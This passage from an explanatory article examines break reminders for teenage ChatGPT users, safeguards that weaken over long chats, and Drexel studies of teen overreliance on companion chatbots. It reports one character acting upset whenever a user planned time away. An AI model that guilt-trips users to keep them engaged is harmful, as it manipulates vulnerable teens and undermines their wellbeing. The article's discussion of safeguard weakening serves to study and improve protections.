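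Pausing and then returning to the same chat would probably not remove the problem. OpenAI linked the weakening to the growing number of messages, and a pause doesn't reduce that number. ChatGPT draws on the earlier messages in a chat when it writes a reply, so a teen who stops after message 150 and returns after dinner will continue from message 151. The break may still help the teen, who might calm down or talk to a parent.

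Starting a new chat would solve the length problem, but ChatGPT may not connect a teen's talk of suicide in one chat with a harmless-looking question in the next. To address this, OpenAI uses "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that it keeps for a limited time and uses only in serious cases. After this and related changes, safe responses across separate chats rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on the model that was then ChatGPT's default. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so ChatGPT may sometimes rely on a mistaken one.

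The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggested that break reminders track the length of a single chat. If so, they are at least a sensible way to catch conversations in which the safeguards may be weakening. A reminder meant for that purpose should suggest opening a new chat as well as taking a break.

### What teenagers write about heavy use

The trial's participants were adults who mostly chatted for about five minutes a day. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), a Drexel University study, includes accounts from teenagers who chat for hours. It analyses 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by users who described themselves as 13 to 17.

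The researchers looked for six signs that psychologists use to identify behavioural addiction, and found all of them:

- conflict between wanting to continue and feeling bad about it;
- salience, when the activity dominates someone's thoughts and routines;
- withdrawal, or distress when they stop;
- tolerance, a need for more and more;
- relapse after quitting;
- mood modification, which means using the activity to feel better.

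In about 19% of the posts, writers expressed frustration with their own use. In 14% they described an attachment to a character, and in 5% they described quitting and then returning. One teen reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Others wrote about lost sleep, skipped classes and neglected friends.

These percentages don't measure how common such problems are. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so they mostly found teens who were already worried. Character.AI's characters also probably encourage more attachment than ChatGPT does.

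The posts are more useful on why teens cut back. In 13% of them, the writer had realized that the habit was doing harm. Another 6% mentioned new friends, a relationship or other commitments, and 5% described losing interest after Character.AI restricted its content. A break reminder might help a teen notice the harm a little sooner. But several writers had deleted and reinstalled the app many times, which suggests that the difficulty for the most attached teens is staying away.

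Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* quotes the researchers on three features that they think set chatbots apart from games and social media: personalisation, memory, and the mix of text, voice and images. In their view, these features make it hard to tell overreliance apart from a relationship that feels real.

The team's second study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), looked more closely at memory, drawing on 3,930 posts about several chatbots, including ChatGPT. The researchers used a language model to pick out posts that teens had probably written, so the ages are estimates. Users described repeatedly reminding a character of things it had forgotten, and treated a change in its personality as a loss. One compared a ChatGPT update to an unwanted breakup.

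Some of these accounts are directly relevant to breaks. One user wrote that a character acted upset whenever they said they would be away for a while, which works against any reminder to stop. Another had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. A third was getting good results in hard classes but kept thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke, a distraction that would not be included in minutes of use.

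Neither Drexel study followed the same teens over time, so the posts don't show whether heavy use usually came before or after the distress. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same group of teens every few months and using the app's records to measure their time on it, instead of asking them to remember.

### Minutes or design

If a chatbot's memory and warmth create attachment, a timer measures the wrong thing. A teen who spends three hours on a history essay and then forgets about ChatGPT would see a break reminder, but one who spends 20 minutes a night telling it what she tells nobody else would not. Short emotional chats may be getting more common. The magazine Brain & Life cites a 2026 study in which nearly one in five teens and young adults said they used chatbots when stressed, angry or sad, up from one in eight a year earlier.

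To identify emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and sets no threshold in minutes of use. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

There is little experimental evidence that design is to blame, however. The trial tested one form of warmth, the engaging voice, and found no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. It could not test memory, because that feature was available in every group. Phang and colleagues suggested that a future trial could require some people to personalise ChatGPT and forbid others from doing so. The Reddit posts show that users care about memory, and some were most upset when a character forgot them, but the posts do not show that users would be better off without it.

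The case for tracking time spent on ChatGPT is that heavy use can be a warning sign even if the time itself does no harm. Phang and colleagues found that total time predicted emotional use of ChatGPT better than any other factor they examined. Among people free to choose their topics, heavier users also devoted a larger share of their conversations to small talk. OpenAI can also measure time without analysing what a teen has written, which matters for privacy.

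Time spent with a chatbot can also harm teens directly by displacing other things. A teen who chats from midnight to 1 a.m. on a school night loses an hour of sleep, even if the chatbot is designed without warmth or memory. The Drexel researchers recommend addressing both time and design, with usage tracking and personalised limits alongside emotional check-ins and easier ways to leave.

Session length would be a warning sign with many false alarms, though. Suppose 2% of users have a very long session in a given week, including all of the 0.15% who show signs of attachment by OpenAI's figure. Only about one in 13 people with long sessions would then show signs of attachment, and fewer if some attached users keep their chats short. A reminder is reasonable at those odds because the other 12 can dismiss it in about a second. A lockout would interrupt those 12 for longer, often during homework.
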